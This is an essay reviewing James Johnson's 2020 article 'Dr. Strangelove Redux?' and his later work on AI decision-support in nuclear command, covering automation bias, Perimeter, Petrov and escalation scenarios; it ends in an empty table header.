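# James Johnson's "Dr. Strangelove Redux?": AI in Nuclear Command and the Risk of Escalation

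## Automated nuclear command and the doomsday machine before 2020

In April 2020 James Johnson's *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines: Dr. Strangelove Redux?* asked whether artificial intelligence (AI) would make nuclear crises more dangerous. Johnson, then at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California, did not expect any government to knowingly give a machine the power to launch. He worried that software adopted to advise commanders might gradually replace their own judgement. The subtitle refers to Stanley Kubrick's 1964 film, in which a machine ends the world by retaliating automatically. Both superpowers had automated parts of nuclear command long before modern AI existed, and Johnson's argument draws on that history and on a short, lively debate of the late 2010s.

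### How nuclear command works

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, links, command posts and procedures that leaders use to learn of an attack and to order or withhold nuclear use. Satellites and radars watch for launches, and warning centres interpret the signals. Landlines, radios and satellite links carry reports to leaders and orders to the crews of silos, submarines and bombers.

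Specialists call the basic requirement for nuclear command "always/never": the weapons must always work when a legitimate leader orders their use, and must never go off otherwise. Johnson uses the standard terms, positive control for the first demand and negative control for the second. The two conflict, since every lock that stops a rogue officer also adds a way for a genuine order to fail. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) quote the political scientist Scott Sagan, who judged it effectively "impossible" to meet both demands. They also give an example of how automation shifts the balance between them. After the Cold War, Russia and the United States stopped aiming their missiles at each other in peacetime, which their leaders could accept partly because computers would reportedly restore the wartime targets in about ten seconds. But a Russian missile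 launched by accident, without a flight plan, would reportedly also revert to its American target.

*Second-strike capability* is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Submarines at sea and missiles on moving trucks provide it because an attacker cannot be sure of finding them all. *Strategic stability* is the condition in which no nuclear state has a strong incentive to strike first, and *crisis stability* is the same condition during a confrontation such as the Cuban missile crisis. Geist and Lohn (2018) write in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* that the threat of a huge automatic retaliation is ideal for discouraging a surprise attack in peacetime but "a recipe for disaster" in a crisis, when both sides are moving forces to show resolve.

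*Pre-delegation* means authorizing a subordinate or a machine in advance to use force under set conditions. According to Bruce Blair's *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993), American commanders had pre-delegated authority from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s to order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with the national leadership and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of seeking and checking information oneself. In 2003, early in the Iraq War, crews of the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. Both times, humans had the final authority to fire and trusted a mistaken signal from the automated radar. Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question". Horowitz and colleagues also cite flight-simulator experiments in which people with very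 good but imperfect automation missed problems it had not flagged, and followed it even when their training suggested danger.

*Accidental escalation* starts with an unintended event, such as a malfunction that sends a nuclear-armed drone out of its operators' control. *Inadvertent escalation* starts with a deliberate act that one side did not expect the other to see as escalatory. For example, one side in a conventional war might attack a satellite that carries both nuclear and non-nuclear communications, hoping only to disrupt the enemy's army, and the enemy might mistake the attack for the start of a nuclear strike. Horowitz and colleagues know of no war that began by accident, though accidents have raised tensions many times.

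### Kahn's machine and Kubrick's

In the late 1950s the American strategist Herman Kahn imagined a doomsday machine whose computers would detect an unacceptable provocation and retaliate automatically and irrevocably. Geist and Lohn stress that Kahn meant it as a thought experiment in how *not* to conduct nuclear strategy, but novelists and film-makers adopted the idea.

In Kubrick's film a deranged American general sends a wing of bombers to attack the Soviet Union. The President tries to call them back, but one gets through. Before it does, he learns from the Soviet ambassador that Moscow has built a device that will wipe out life on Earth if a bomb falls on Soviet soil. Nobody can switch it off, because any attempt to disarm it sets it off. Dr. Strangelove, the President's scientific adviser, points out that such a device is useless if it is kept secret. The Soviet leader had planned to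 announce it a few days later.

The film is a satire, but the reasoning behind the device is fairly reasonable. Once a country has suffered a nuclear attack, retaliating will not bring anyone back and may invite further strikes. An attacker might therefore gamble that the surviving leaders will hold their fire. The device removes that possibility by retaliating automatically. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested threats of this kind in survey experiments. They explain the advantage as tying one's own hands, and compare it to a game of chicken in which one driver throws the steering wheel out of the car, so the other has to swerve.

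An automated nuclear response can deter an enemy only if the enemy knows about it, which is the basis of the film's joke about secrecy. Real governments would face this problem too, because automation consists largely of software, which they cannot easily show to an enemy. Horowitz and colleagues borrow Kahn's image of a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window. They compare a state that automates its response but cannot prove it to a driver who has torn out the wheel but cannot throw it out. Such a state gives up its own flexibility without gaining any deterrence.

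Even if the doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove* had been announced, a single mistake would still have been fatal because the machine could not be stopped. An off-switch would have made the threat less believable by bringing back the hesitation that the machine was built to remove. Publicity probably would not have saved anyone in the film either, because a general ordered the attack against his own government's wishes.

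### Perimeter, the Soviet "Dead Hand"

The Soviet Union built a system that P. D. Smith's essay *the dead hand* (2009) compares closely with Strangelove's description. Its name was Perimeter, and its nickname "Dead Hand". Soviet planners feared a strike that would kill the leadership before it could give an order. Descriptions vary, but those of Blair, who interviewed Russians who had designed and operated the system, and of Horowitz and colleagues fit together roughly like this:

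1. In a crisis, the General Staff (the highest military body) switches the system on. It sends a special radio station part of the codes that unlock the missiles.
2. Sensors for light, radiation, ground tremors and air pressure register any nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
3. If they register one, the system checks whether its link to the General Staff still works.
4. If no order to halt arrives within a set time, somewhere between about 15 minutes and an hour, authority to launch passes to duty officers in an underground bunker.
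5. Command rockets take off and fly over the missile fields for about half an hour, broadcasting the order to fire. The missiles below can launch without any action by their own crews.

On 13 November 1984 American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles, fired 40 minutes apart, in what looked like a routine test. Blair later identified it as an exercise of Perimeter. The first missile carried the radio transmitter and relayed a launch order from space to the second, which left its silo and flew towards a test area on the Kamchatka peninsula. In *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, Ezra Beudot writes that Perimeter entered service in 1985 and had three officers in the bunker.

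Sources differ on what those officers were there to do. In Horowitz and colleagues' reconstruction, they make the final decision, although the system has bypassed their usual superiors. Blair described a small team that carried out "certain mechanical procedures" while the rest ran by itself, which sounds much less like a decision. Geist and Lohn report that Moscow considered a fully automatic version but apparently rejected it in favour of one that always required a human. According to the Kirkus Reviews review of David Hoffman's history of the system, some senior officers had wanted full automation because they feared that human operators might suffer pangs of conscience. A few former officials told interviewers that the system never entered service, though they may have meant the automatic version. Johnson cites a 2011 newspaper interview in which the commander of Russia's missile forces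 confirmed that Perimeter existed and was operational.

Perimeter differed from the film's machine in needing someone to switch it on and, on most accounts, someone to complete the launch. Moscow also kept it secret from Washington, which appears to repeat the blunder in *Dr. Strangelove*. Former Soviet officers, as Horowitz and colleagues report, explained the secrecy differently, saying the system's purpose was to restrain the Soviet leadership. A leader who received an ambiguous warning could activate Perimeter and wait, confident that retaliation would follow if the attack proved real, and so would feel less pressure to launch at once. If that is right, automation was meant to give people more time to judge. Blair still thought the risk of an accidental launch was impossible to know and sure to rise in a crisis, when the General Staff would switch the system on.

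### Two warnings from 1983

Perimeter dealt with the last step, the launch. Two other Soviet systems, which only supplied information, are closer to what Johnson had in mind.

The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, developed a computer program called VRYAN (a Russian acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack") to track the balance of power with the United States. According to Horowitz and colleagues, its purpose was to determine when Soviet leaders would need to strike first to stop the United States from gaining decisive superiority. Johnson describes it slightly differently, as a program to warn of an American first strike. Its results depended on reports from intelligence officers, who tended to submit ones that matched what the leadership already believed about American intentions. The program's numerical output therefore reinforced those beliefs, and the leadership grew more afraid.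 Many Soviet leaders had trained as engineers, which may have made them trust a quantitative result more than other advice. The fear peaked in November 1983, when Moscow allegedly raised the readiness of some forces because it suspected that a NATO exercise, Able Archer 83, was cover for a real attack.

Weeks earlier, in September, the Soviet satellite warning system had reported five incoming American missiles. This was a *false positive*, a warning of an attack that is not happening. A *false negative* is a failure to detect a real attack. A siren sounded and a red screen flashed "launch" in front of Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, and the computer gave the warning its highest level of confidence. Petrov thought the chance that the warning was real was about even, but he had "a funny feeling in my gut" and reported a malfunction to his superiors.

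People often tell the Petrov incident as a story about one man's good sense, and it is, but Horowitz and colleagues also draw a lesson about design from it. The satellite had detected a flash of light, but the screen presented an interpretation, "missile strike," as fact. A display that read "flash" would have left the interpreting to Petrov and made automation bias less likely, though it would have added a step when minutes counted. I think most readers would find VRYAN more troubling, because there was no single alarm that anyone could disbelieve.

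### The debate from 2016 to 2019

Kareem Ayoub and Kenneth Payne brought AI into the argument with a 2016 paper on strategy, in the journal that later published Johnson. Payne's *Artificial Intelligence versus mission command* (2015) had already set out one of its themes. Payne argued that battlefield AI will act too fast for senior commanders to supervise, and that they cannot solve the problem by writing down their wishes beforehand, because leaders often discover what they want, and how hard they will fight for it, only as events unfold. He still opposed a ban, arguing that rivals would not observe one.

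Geist and Lohn drew on three workshops that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, held in 2017 with nuclear and AI specialists. Looking ahead to 2040, they argued that AI could upset nuclear stability without being connected to a launcher. An AI that had beaten humans at war games might gain as much influence as a human adviser, or more, whether or not it deserved it. An enemy might also corrupt its training data or feed it misleading inputs. Geist and Lohn expected the danger to be greatest just after a new capability arrived, and thought a mature system might eventually make fewer errors than people do.

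The participants disagreed about much of this. Some could not imagine leaders letting a computer influence a nuclear decision, while others easily could, and the split seemed to follow age. That same year, *The Machine Beneath* (Price, Walker and Wiley, 2018), an article on AI and strategic decisions, opened with an imagined nuclear exchange between the United States and China in 2024. Johnson would later use the same device.

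Horowitz and colleagues gave the fullest account of automation's benefits and risks. Automation could reduce false alarms, protect communications and give leaders more time. It could also mislead them, particularly because a warning system for nuclear attack would have no real examples of such an attack to learn from. Good performance in peacetime would be little evidence of how the system would perform in a crisis, and might lull leaders into trusting the system. Horowitz and colleagues predicted that the states least sure of their second-strike capability would accept the most risk. Their main example is China, whose officials reportedly worry more about missing a real attack than about a false alarm.

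In August 2019, Lowther and McGiffin proposed going much further in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*. They argued that new weapons were leaving an American president too little time to respond. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive and a submarine's missile about 15, but a hypersonic cruise missile might take six. They considered a sturdier second-strike force, a policy of striking first on warning, and placing missiles close enough to rivals to put them under the same pressure. Their fourth option was an AI system that would detect an attack, choose among responses the president had approved in advance, and direct the forces. They acknowledged that this went beyond Perimeter, since the machine would select the response. They also wrote that their main concern was the shrinking response time, whichever remedy Washington chose.

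Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, reported Lowther and McGiffin's proposal for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* under a headline that anticipated Johnson's subtitle. O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, disputed the proposal's premises. He argued that Russia's new glide vehicle is harder to track than an ordinary intercontinental missile but slower over a long flight, so it gives leaders more warning, and that American submarines at sea would survive a surprise attack in any case. Lowther and McGiffin had cited a program's mastery of the board game Go. O'Brien replied that a Go player always knows where the stones are, whereas an enemy in a nuclear crisis would be destroying sensors and planting false data. He considered mobile command posts and a presidential aircraft that can refuel in flight safer ways to give leaders more time, and concluded that AI should be "a decision-aid,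 not the decision-maker itself". Johnson's article, published seven months later, questioned whether AI would stay in that supporting role.

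## The 2020 article: from decision support to delegation

Johnson starts from the premise that nuclear states want to keep people in charge. He saw "general agreement" among them not to hand machines any decision that directly affects nuclear command, partly because nobody can reliably predict or explain what a machine-learning system will do. His concern is with *decision-support systems*, meaning software that gathers, interprets or predicts information and recommends actions while a human formally decides. Put in order, his argument goes like this:

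1. Nuclear states will not knowingly let machines decide on a launch, but they will use AI more and more for advice on nuclear matters.
2. Once AI appears to match or beat people at military planning or war games, officers will come to rate its recommendations as highly as their own judgement, or higher, even when they cannot follow its reasoning.
3. Requiring a human to approve each decision will not reliably correct this, because people who share a task with a machine tend to check less.
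4. Advice on tactical matters, such as what a satellite has detected, also shapes strategic choices, including choices about nuclear weapons.
5. Software may therefore replace commanders' critical thinking, empathy, creativity and intuition without anyone having decided that it should.

In the published abstract, Johnson writes that AI support tools will be destabilizing *if* defence planners come to see them as a "panacea" for the failings of human thought. In his manuscript's abstract, he wrote that the tools "will be fundamentally destabilizing" and added the condition afterwards in a separate fragment. *Dr. Strangelove Redux?* (Johnson, 2020), a notice on his institute's website, also uses the conditional wording, and in the body of the article he calls such tools "not necessarily destabilizing". The conditional claim is the fairer one to test.

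Horowitz and colleagues had already warned that leaders might treat AI as a panacea for missing data and poor analysis. Johnson worried about leaders who want AI to correct flaws in their own thinking. Such leaders would probably find it harder to overrule the machine, because they already distrust their own judgement.

### Why officers might defer to a machine

Johnson's prediction depends on how capable AI looks, which may differ from how capable it is. He points to two programs from DeepMind, Google's AI company. In 2016 AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and in one game it played a move that "no human would ever do". In 2019 AlphaStar beat a leading player of StarCraft II, a fast-moving war game in which players have incomplete information. In a footnote Johnson doubts that such successes would carry over to a system as complex and unpredictable as NC3. This doubt doesn't undermine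 his argument, because an officer who has watched a machine win war games may still trust it in a crisis.

Johnson draws the rest of his support from psychology. People are slow to trust information from an algorithm, but they trust it more as it proves reliable, and may keep trusting it even when evidence suggests it is wrong. They tend to treat a computer that shares their task as a team-mate, and to favour it much as they would a human colleague. They also tend to make less effort in a group than alone, which is called *social loafing*, and Johnson expects officers to do the same when they share their work with a machine. He adds that people will harm others when an authority figure orders it, and that operators may come to see a more intelligent machine as such an authority.

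The point about authority is the weakest. Johnson cites a social psychology textbook on obedience to people, but he extends the idea to software himself. Some evidence also points against it. Horowitz and colleagues describe research by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey in which people preferred human forecasters even after seeing an algorithm outperform them, and lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a person after a mistake. Johnson accepts that people distrust machines at first, but expects the distrust to wear off. Whether it does in nuclear warning might depend on the system's record. Officers could start ignoring a system after a few false alarms, or come to believe its every alert after years without one.

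The usual safeguard is to keep a human "in the loop", so that nothing happens without a person's approval. Johnson writes that this does "not appear to alleviate automation bias". He cites *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review in which Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found that people grow complacent about automation when they have several tasks at once and manual work competes for their attention. People in a command post would probably face those conditions during a crisis. But Johnson adds in a footnote that people who knew about automation bias and had trained against it made fewer errors of certain kinds. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a later report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that interface design still contributes to the bias even among highly trained users such as pilots.

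### What happened with Patriot

Johnson mentions the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 only in a footnote, although they support his argument better than anything else he cites. The fullest account is Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), a study for the US Army Research Laboratory (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to its users). American Patriot units fired on 11 targets during the invasion of Iraq. Nine were ballistic missiles. The other two were friendly aircraft, and three aircrew died. The system had classified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

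Operational tests had already shown that Patriot misclassified targets, but the crews' training did not cover this problem. The training was largely rote drills, and the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key posts. Hawley cautioned against blaming the operators too much, since in one sense they did what the Army had taught them. Over 25 years, engineers had added more and more automation to cope with harder threats. The crew's job changed "by degrees" from running the system to supervising it, but the Army did not adapt its training, procedures or staffing to match. Johnson fears something very similar in nuclear command.

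The official response fits his argument less well. In 2004 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, recommended *more* human control of Patriot, along with training on confusing scenarios with surprises. Hawley held that soldiers should be the ultimate decision makers, and he did not count "uncritical acquiescence" to the machine as control. So a human in the loop can help, provided they have the time, knowledge and training to disagree. Johnson is right about a person who is there only to approve. A nuclear launch would also normally involve more people than firing a missile battery, all with stronger reasons to hesitate, as Petrov did in 1983.

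### From tactical advice to strategic choice

Johnson argues that the distinction between tactical and strategic uses of AI is not "a binary one", so a government can't assume it is safe because it uses AI only for lower-level work. Several of his examples come from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Its RAID program aimed to predict an enemy force's goals, movements and possibly emotions five hours ahead, and in tests between 2004 and 2008 it was faster and more accurate than human planners. Another program, Deep Green, was meant to help officers anticipate an adversary's intentions.

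None of these programs could launch a weapon, but a commander might rely on similar software to understand what was happening. Johnson notes that if an enemy attacked communications shared by nuclear and non-nuclear forces, a warning system would have to classify the attack as part of a conventional campaign or the prelude to a nuclear strike. Although this is formally a question for intelligence analysts, the answer would largely determine the response.

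### How AI advice could make a crisis worse

Johnson describes several routes to escalation, one of which is that machines may misread signals. A state in a crisis often tries to show that it is willing to fight while also looking for a way out. Johnson argues that an algorithm pursuing fixed goals cannot empathize with an adversary, so it might register the threat but miss the restraint. If both sides use AI, each system also has to interpret the other. His footnote on Vietnam suggests that people are not very good at this either. Game theory influenced American bombing plans there, and it made people in war seem more predictable than they are.

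The lack of real data makes the problem worse, because developers would have to train a warning system almost entirely on simulations, which Johnson considers extremely risky. Better sensors would not solve the problem, since a state preparing to strike first might look much like one preparing to fire back against an attack it expects, as Horowitz and colleagues point out.

According to Johnson, officers at NORAD, the North American warning command, have less than three minutes to assess and confirm the first signs of an attack. He fears that AI will speed events up until people can no longer control or even understand them. But he also says that AI might give commanders more time by improving the flow of information, and complains that strategists have overlooked this. Both effects are plausible, and he does not estimate which would be larger.

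Johnson also worries about overconfidence, which could do harm without a malfunction or false alarm. Leaders in a nuclear crisis are cautious partly because they do not know what the enemy will do. If software appeared to predict the enemy's next move, a government might risk a provocation it would otherwise think too dangerous. He suggests the temptation to act with certainty may be a more central risk than bias in the software.

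Finally, someone could tamper with the information a warning system receives. In Johnson's account, the software and its operators might both fail to detect this. If the operators did detect it, they would struggle to work out in time who was responsible and what the intruder wanted. Their government might then put its nuclear forces on higher alert as a precaution. Tampering could also hide a real attack.

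Johnson also sees benefits alongside these dangers. AI could help defend NC3 against physical and cyber attack, make early warning more accurate and take over repetitive work that tires people. Drones could replace signal rockets as a backup communications network when satellites fail. More reliable information might also reassure leaders that no first strike is coming. He grants that machines may be less prone than commanders to groupthink or to committing more resources to a failing course of action. Elsewhere, however, he predicts that AI in NC3 will continue to show human biases because people will remain involved in building and using it. If so, planners who adopt AI to cure bias may end up with the same biases in a form that looks more objective.

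### Would authoritarian states automate first?

Johnson expects non-democratic states to find automation more attractive than democracies do. A regime that fears a coup or foreign interference could use it to keep nuclear weapons in the hands of a small, trusted circle. He gives China, North Korea and Pakistan as examples. Voters, allies and settled relations between civilian leaders and the military should make democracies more reluctant. In a shorter version for the Modern War Institute at West Point, he added that autocrats who believe their survival is at stake may assume the worst about an adversary, and that biased intelligence services may distort what they see.

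The evidence for this is thin, and some of it points the other way. Johnson reports that China keeps its warheads separate from its missiles and shows no sign of having pre-delegated launch authority. He also found no unambiguous evidence in open sources that China was using AI in its NC3 or planned to do so soon. By contrast, the United States, by his account, stated in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review that it would pursue technologies such as machine learning to make strategic decisions faster. The boldest proposal for an automated response, by Lowther and McGiffin, was also American. Johnson's Soviet example, VRYAN, is also weak support, because it estimated danger and did nothing to keep control in fewer hands.

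Johnson also combines regime type with another possible cause. Horowitz and colleagues also mention the fear of coups, but they link automation mainly to a state's fear of losing its second-strike capability. China and North Korea are authoritarian and, on Johnson's account, may also doubt that their arsenals would survive an attack, so these cases cannot show which cause matters more. A better test would be a democracy with a vulnerable arsenal or an autocracy with a secure one. In his conclusion, Johnson writes that, other things being equal, a state confident in its ability to retaliate will be less inclined to over-rely on autonomous systems. That claim is easier to defend and does not depend on regime type. Fear of a coup might even discourage automation, since a ruler who distrusts the generals has little reason to trust the engineers who write the software.

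### State A and State B

Johnson illustrates the danger with a fictional crisis between two states. A third party, perhaps a terrorist, leaks false information to an open crowdsourcing platform, suggesting that State A's mobile nuclear missile launchers are moving suspiciously. State B cannot tell whether the information is genuine, and its public is demanding a response. State B believes it is the target of an unprovoked attack and escalates.

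Johnson thinks unequal capabilities would make this more likely. India, Pakistan and North Korea, for example, have much weaker early-warning systems than the United States, so they have less information to check a rumour against. He also cites a real case from 2017, in which fake alerts on phones and social media told American defence personnel to evacuate the Korean peninsula. That episode did not lead to war, and he says in a footnote that his fictional crisis could also end peacefully. Software might expose the leak before it did severe damage, or State A might reassure State B through diplomats or a back channel. He is less hopeful once a falsehood has gone viral.

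Johnson calls this accidental escalation, but the closest term is probably catalytic nuclear war, a war between two states that a third party provokes. State B's leaders act on purpose, on the basis of a lie, so the escalation isn't accidental. It also isn't inadvertent in the usual sense, because they presumably know that State A will regard their action as escalatory. Johnson took up catalytic nuclear war in later work.

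The scenario also has little to do with his main argument. No machine in it holds command or advises State B. AI might help someone forge the information, but the pressure to act comes from the public, and automation bias plays no part. To illustrate the argument, the scenario would need State B's warning software to take in the false report and raise its estimate of the threat, and officers to accept the result without checking. Johnson comes close to this when he asks whether early-warning systems should take any account of social media, but he does not include it in the scenario.

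### The doomsday machine and the steering wheel

Despite the article's title, Johnson writes very little about *Dr. Strangelove*. He mentions the film's machine in one clause, when describing the fears of "alarmists". They worry that AI will surpass human intelligence, like Skynet in the *Terminator* films, or that machines without empathy will pursue fixed goals with disastrous results, like Strangelove's device. He does not develop the comparison, and it is just as brief in the Modern War Institute version.

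Johnson makes more use of Kahn's game of chicken. He compares a state that cannot show an enemy its automated response with a driver who tears out the steering wheel but cannot throw it away. Horowitz and colleagues had made the same comparison a few months earlier in nearly the same words, though Johnson's footnote there credits only Kahn.

Both images fit Johnson's argument poorly because they involve a state that automates on purpose, which he considers unlikely. His main argument is about officers who keep the authority to decide but gradually come to defer to software. This would be worse than the situation in the film in one respect, because the government would not know it had happened and so could not warn anyone, whereas the Soviet leader knew what he had built and intended to announce it. It would be much safer in another respect, because a single sceptical officer might be enough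 to interrupt the habit of deference, while nobody could stop Strangelove's machine.

### What Johnson proposes

Johnson's most concrete proposal is that the great powers agree to ban both the use of AI to authorize a nuclear launch and malicious software that targets an adversary's NC3. He doubts that anyone could verify compliance, but thinks a shared norm would be worth exploring anyway. He sees only a "remote" chance that Washington and Beijing or Moscow would accept limits on technology that targets each other's NC3.

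He also recommends reviving the suspended strategic stability talks between the United States and China, possibly including Russia, and protecting NC3 against forged information. Technical "circuit breakers" could interrupt an escalating crisis, although he concedes that they might not reduce the risk, because political decisions also drive escalation. A footnote lists older ideas, such as taking weapons off high alert and promising not to use them first. He asks whether a trusted third party could report the status of nuclear forces in real time, which State B would have needed.

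A ban on AI launch authority would be useful if a government were ever tempted to build a new Perimeter, but by Johnson's own account, nuclear states already agree not to give AI that authority. Every government could obey the ban while its officers fell into the habit of approving whatever the software recommended. Johnson mentions two other measures only in footnotes. Training officers to recognize automation bias would address that problem more directly, and taking weapons off high alert would give them more time to question a recommendation.

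## Johnson's later work, 2021 to 2026

In *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* (2021), Johnson revived the Cold War idea of catalytic nuclear war to describe what happened to State A and State B in his 2020 article. The term comes from chemistry because the third party sets off a war between two others and comes through it unchanged, as a catalyst does in a reaction. Strategists once feared that a small nuclear power would start such a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. It never happened, and many specialists came to regard the idea as unworkable.

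Johnson thinks technology has made catalytic nuclear war more plausible, mainly by making it easier to provoke. A terrorist group that cannot build or steal a bomb might be able to deceive a government that already has one. His summary for the Modern War Institute, *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, opens with a real case from 2016. A website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons, and Pakistan's defence minister replied on Twitter with a reminder that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. Israel's defence ministry then exposed the story as fiction. The episode shows that a crude fake can draw a response from a minister, but it is much weaker evidence that a fake could start a war.

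The summary retells the story of State A and State B, but the pressure to act now comes from State B's military command instead of its public. A new scenario fits Johnson's original argument better. A state hires hackers to make a fake video of a rival's commanders plotting a first strike. The hackers leak it into the supposed target's AI-supported intelligence system, and the target attacks. AI helps both to produce the video and to assess it, a combination that was missing in 2020.

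Johnson clarified his terms in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (2021, in print 2022). He treats inadvertent, accidental and catalytic escalation as three kinds of unintentional escalation, and warns that a single crisis can involve more than one. He takes three causes of inadvertent escalation from the political scientist Barry Posen: the *security dilemma*, in which the steps a state takes to protect itself make its rivals feel less safe; military doctrines that favour attack; and the confusion of war. Johnson argues that AI can aggravate these causes by speeding up events and adding to uncertainty. Kahn had pictured escalation as a ladder with 44 rungs, and Johnson suggests that AI adds rungs and shortcuts, so two states may disagree about how high they have climbed.

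The AI in this model might guide conventional weapons that a rival fears could destroy its nuclear forces. A government could therefore keep AI out of NC3 entirely and still face the problem. Johnson also holds that technology affects war mainly through what leaders believe about the balance of power, so exaggerated beliefs about AI's power might do as much harm as a real capability.

### Can machines predict while humans judge?

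In *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022), Johnson disputes that data analysis and prediction by machines can stay separate from human judgement about what to do. Dividing the work this way is one way to keep people in charge. The OODA loop is the American military theorist John Boyd's description of a decision as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. People often cite it as a case for speed. Johnson concentrates on orientation, the mixture of experience, culture and new information through which people make sense of events. Boyd thought orientation also shapes what people observe.

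If that is right, software that filters and interprets data already does some of the orienting. Johnson cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says that a system has power over people's "cognitive intake" when it chooses what to show them without disclosing what it left out. Petrov's screen in 1983 is a simple example. Johnson expects the boundary to blur further because officers under stress hand mental work to machines, rival states fear being slower, and organisations bend intelligence to suit their politics. He also discusses a "digital triage assistant" that a NATO command was developing with Johns Hopkins University to help decide which casualties should get care first. He asks whether soldiers in an intense situation would defer to it even when the facts in front of them suggested it was wrong.

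Johnson goes further and claims that AI cannot reliably even complement people in understanding the strategic environment. That claim depends heavily on the weaknesses of machine learning in 2022, such as its trouble with novel situations, and will become outdated as the software improves. The argument about filtering would hold even with better software, which might strengthen it by giving officers less reason to look for what was missing. A week later, in *AI, Autonomy, and the Risk of Nuclear War* (2022), Johnson was less categorical, writing that AI could greatly improve commanders' awareness and give them more time to decide.

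### The books, and a paradox

*AI and the Bomb* (2023) brings catalytic war and the escalation model together and adds an "AI-security dilemma". A review in *Arms Control Today*, *Nuclear Deterrence* (2023), picks out three ways in which it differs from the ordinary kind:

- Breakthroughs may come so fast that states feel they must move first.
- Civilian products, such as the data from communication and navigation satellites, may have hidden military uses, so a rival can mistake commerce for a threat.
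- Private firms drive much of the technology, so states come to fear companies as well as each other.

The third difference, about companies, is the most distinctive, because states worried about sudden breakthroughs and dual-use technology long before AI, as the history of rockets shows. As evidence, the reviewer cites Elon Musk's decision in 2023 to change how his Starlink satellites operated, apparently in response to a Russian nuclear threat.

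The review calls the book "the most important book about preventing nuclear war" of recent years. It contains little criticism and does not assess how probable the routes to war Johnson describes are. It calls his remedies "initial ideas" and adds its own proposal that other nuclear powers copy an American review of safeguards against mistaken or unauthorised use.

According to the review, one of those remedies was a ban on AI enhancements to nuclear deterrence capabilities, which he now thought might be an important first step. This is much broader than the ban on AI launch authority that he proposed in 2020. Yet at a seminar on the book, he warned against rules that would dampen AI's benefits, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's report, *Dr. James Johnson on How AI is Transforming Nuclear Deterrence*. He also left open whether commanders would rely on AI too much or distrust it.

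*The AI Commander* (2024) examines the ethics of people and machines fighting as a team. Johnson had set out its central problem in a 2023 commentary for the European Leadership Network, which argued that if armed forces automate the decision loop, AI will become a strategic actor in practice, whether or not anyone intends it. The 2020 article described the same gradual delegation as a risk to crisis stability, and Johnson now treats it as a problem for moral responsibility too. He notes that drone pilots often form deep emotional bonds with the people they target and that many suffer long-term mental harm, so he does not simply assume that machines make war less human.

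In *Revisiting the ‘stability–instability paradox’ in AI-enabled warfare* (2024), Johnson re-examined a theory that the political scientist Glenn Snyder described in 1961. The *stability–instability paradox* is that when two states can destroy each other, the fear of all-out war may make them more willing to fight small ones. On the usual reading, the nuclear stalemate also limits how far those small wars can escalate. Johnson thinks this limit is an illusion, and that every such war carries some risk of nuclear use that neither side fully controls.

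This also changes Johnson's view of AI's benefits. In 2020 he had counted more accurate early warning as a clear benefit. He later quotes the political scientist Robert Jervis's observation that better brakes would not make a game of chicken safer, because the drivers would go faster. Better warning systems might likewise encourage both sides to take bigger risks.

### A flash war in the Taiwan Strait

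Johnson has told one story of an AI-driven nuclear war at least four times. He first set it in 2025, in the War on the Rocks article of 2022, and reused it to open *AI and the Bomb*. The 2024 article moves it to 2030 with almost the same plot. A shorter retelling in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2025), a policy note for an international commission on military AI, goes like this:

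1. A Taiwanese patrol boat collides with an unmanned Chinese vessel.
2. China's AI command systems classify the collision as a deliberate provocation. They recommend sending drones to watch Taiwan's navy and mobilising missile defences.
3. Taiwan's systems treat those moves as aggression, and coastal missile batteries deploy automatically.
4. Algorithms on both sides mistake routine manoeuvres for preparations to attack.
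5. Human operators cannot keep up with the recommendations, and diplomacy falls by the wayside.
6. Within 48 hours there is a limited nuclear exchange.

The note does not specify who orders the exchange or who fights it. Taiwan has no nuclear weapons, and this version does not mention the United States.

The 2022 version is far more precise and covers 85 minutes. The collision happens at 06:30, the day after Taiwan's president has received an American delegation. Bots, deepfakes and false-flag operations worsen the crisis, and China's mobile nuclear launchers begin to move. At 07:20 an American decision-support system recommends a show of force, and five minutes later the White House sends an unmanned bomber over the strait. A Chinese system detects heavier American military communications, raises its estimate of the threat, and at 07:45 advises a limited conventional strike on American bases,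 including Guam. China's military leaders approve it at 07:50. At 07:55 the American system warns of the attack and recommends a limited nuclear strike. Millions die in the exchange that follows, and the designers cannot fully explain the systems' advice.

Both governments had rushed their systems into service before they had finished testing them. The American system was supposed to support "non-lethal" work such as logistics, so the story also illustrates Johnson's doubt that anyone can confine AI to minor tasks.

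"Operation Island Freedom" begins with a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In the 2023 and 2024 versions, Chinese drones lose contact with their controllers and attack an American aircraft carrier on their own. The Pentagon sends a bomber to attack a naval base on Hainan that houses China's nuclear submarines. Beijing believes the Americans are targeting its nuclear deterrent, strikes bases in Japan and Guam, and sets off a nuclear device high above the sea near Hawaii as a warning. Machines have a larger role in the 2025 version.

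| Version | Who decides | What the AI does | Where people could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
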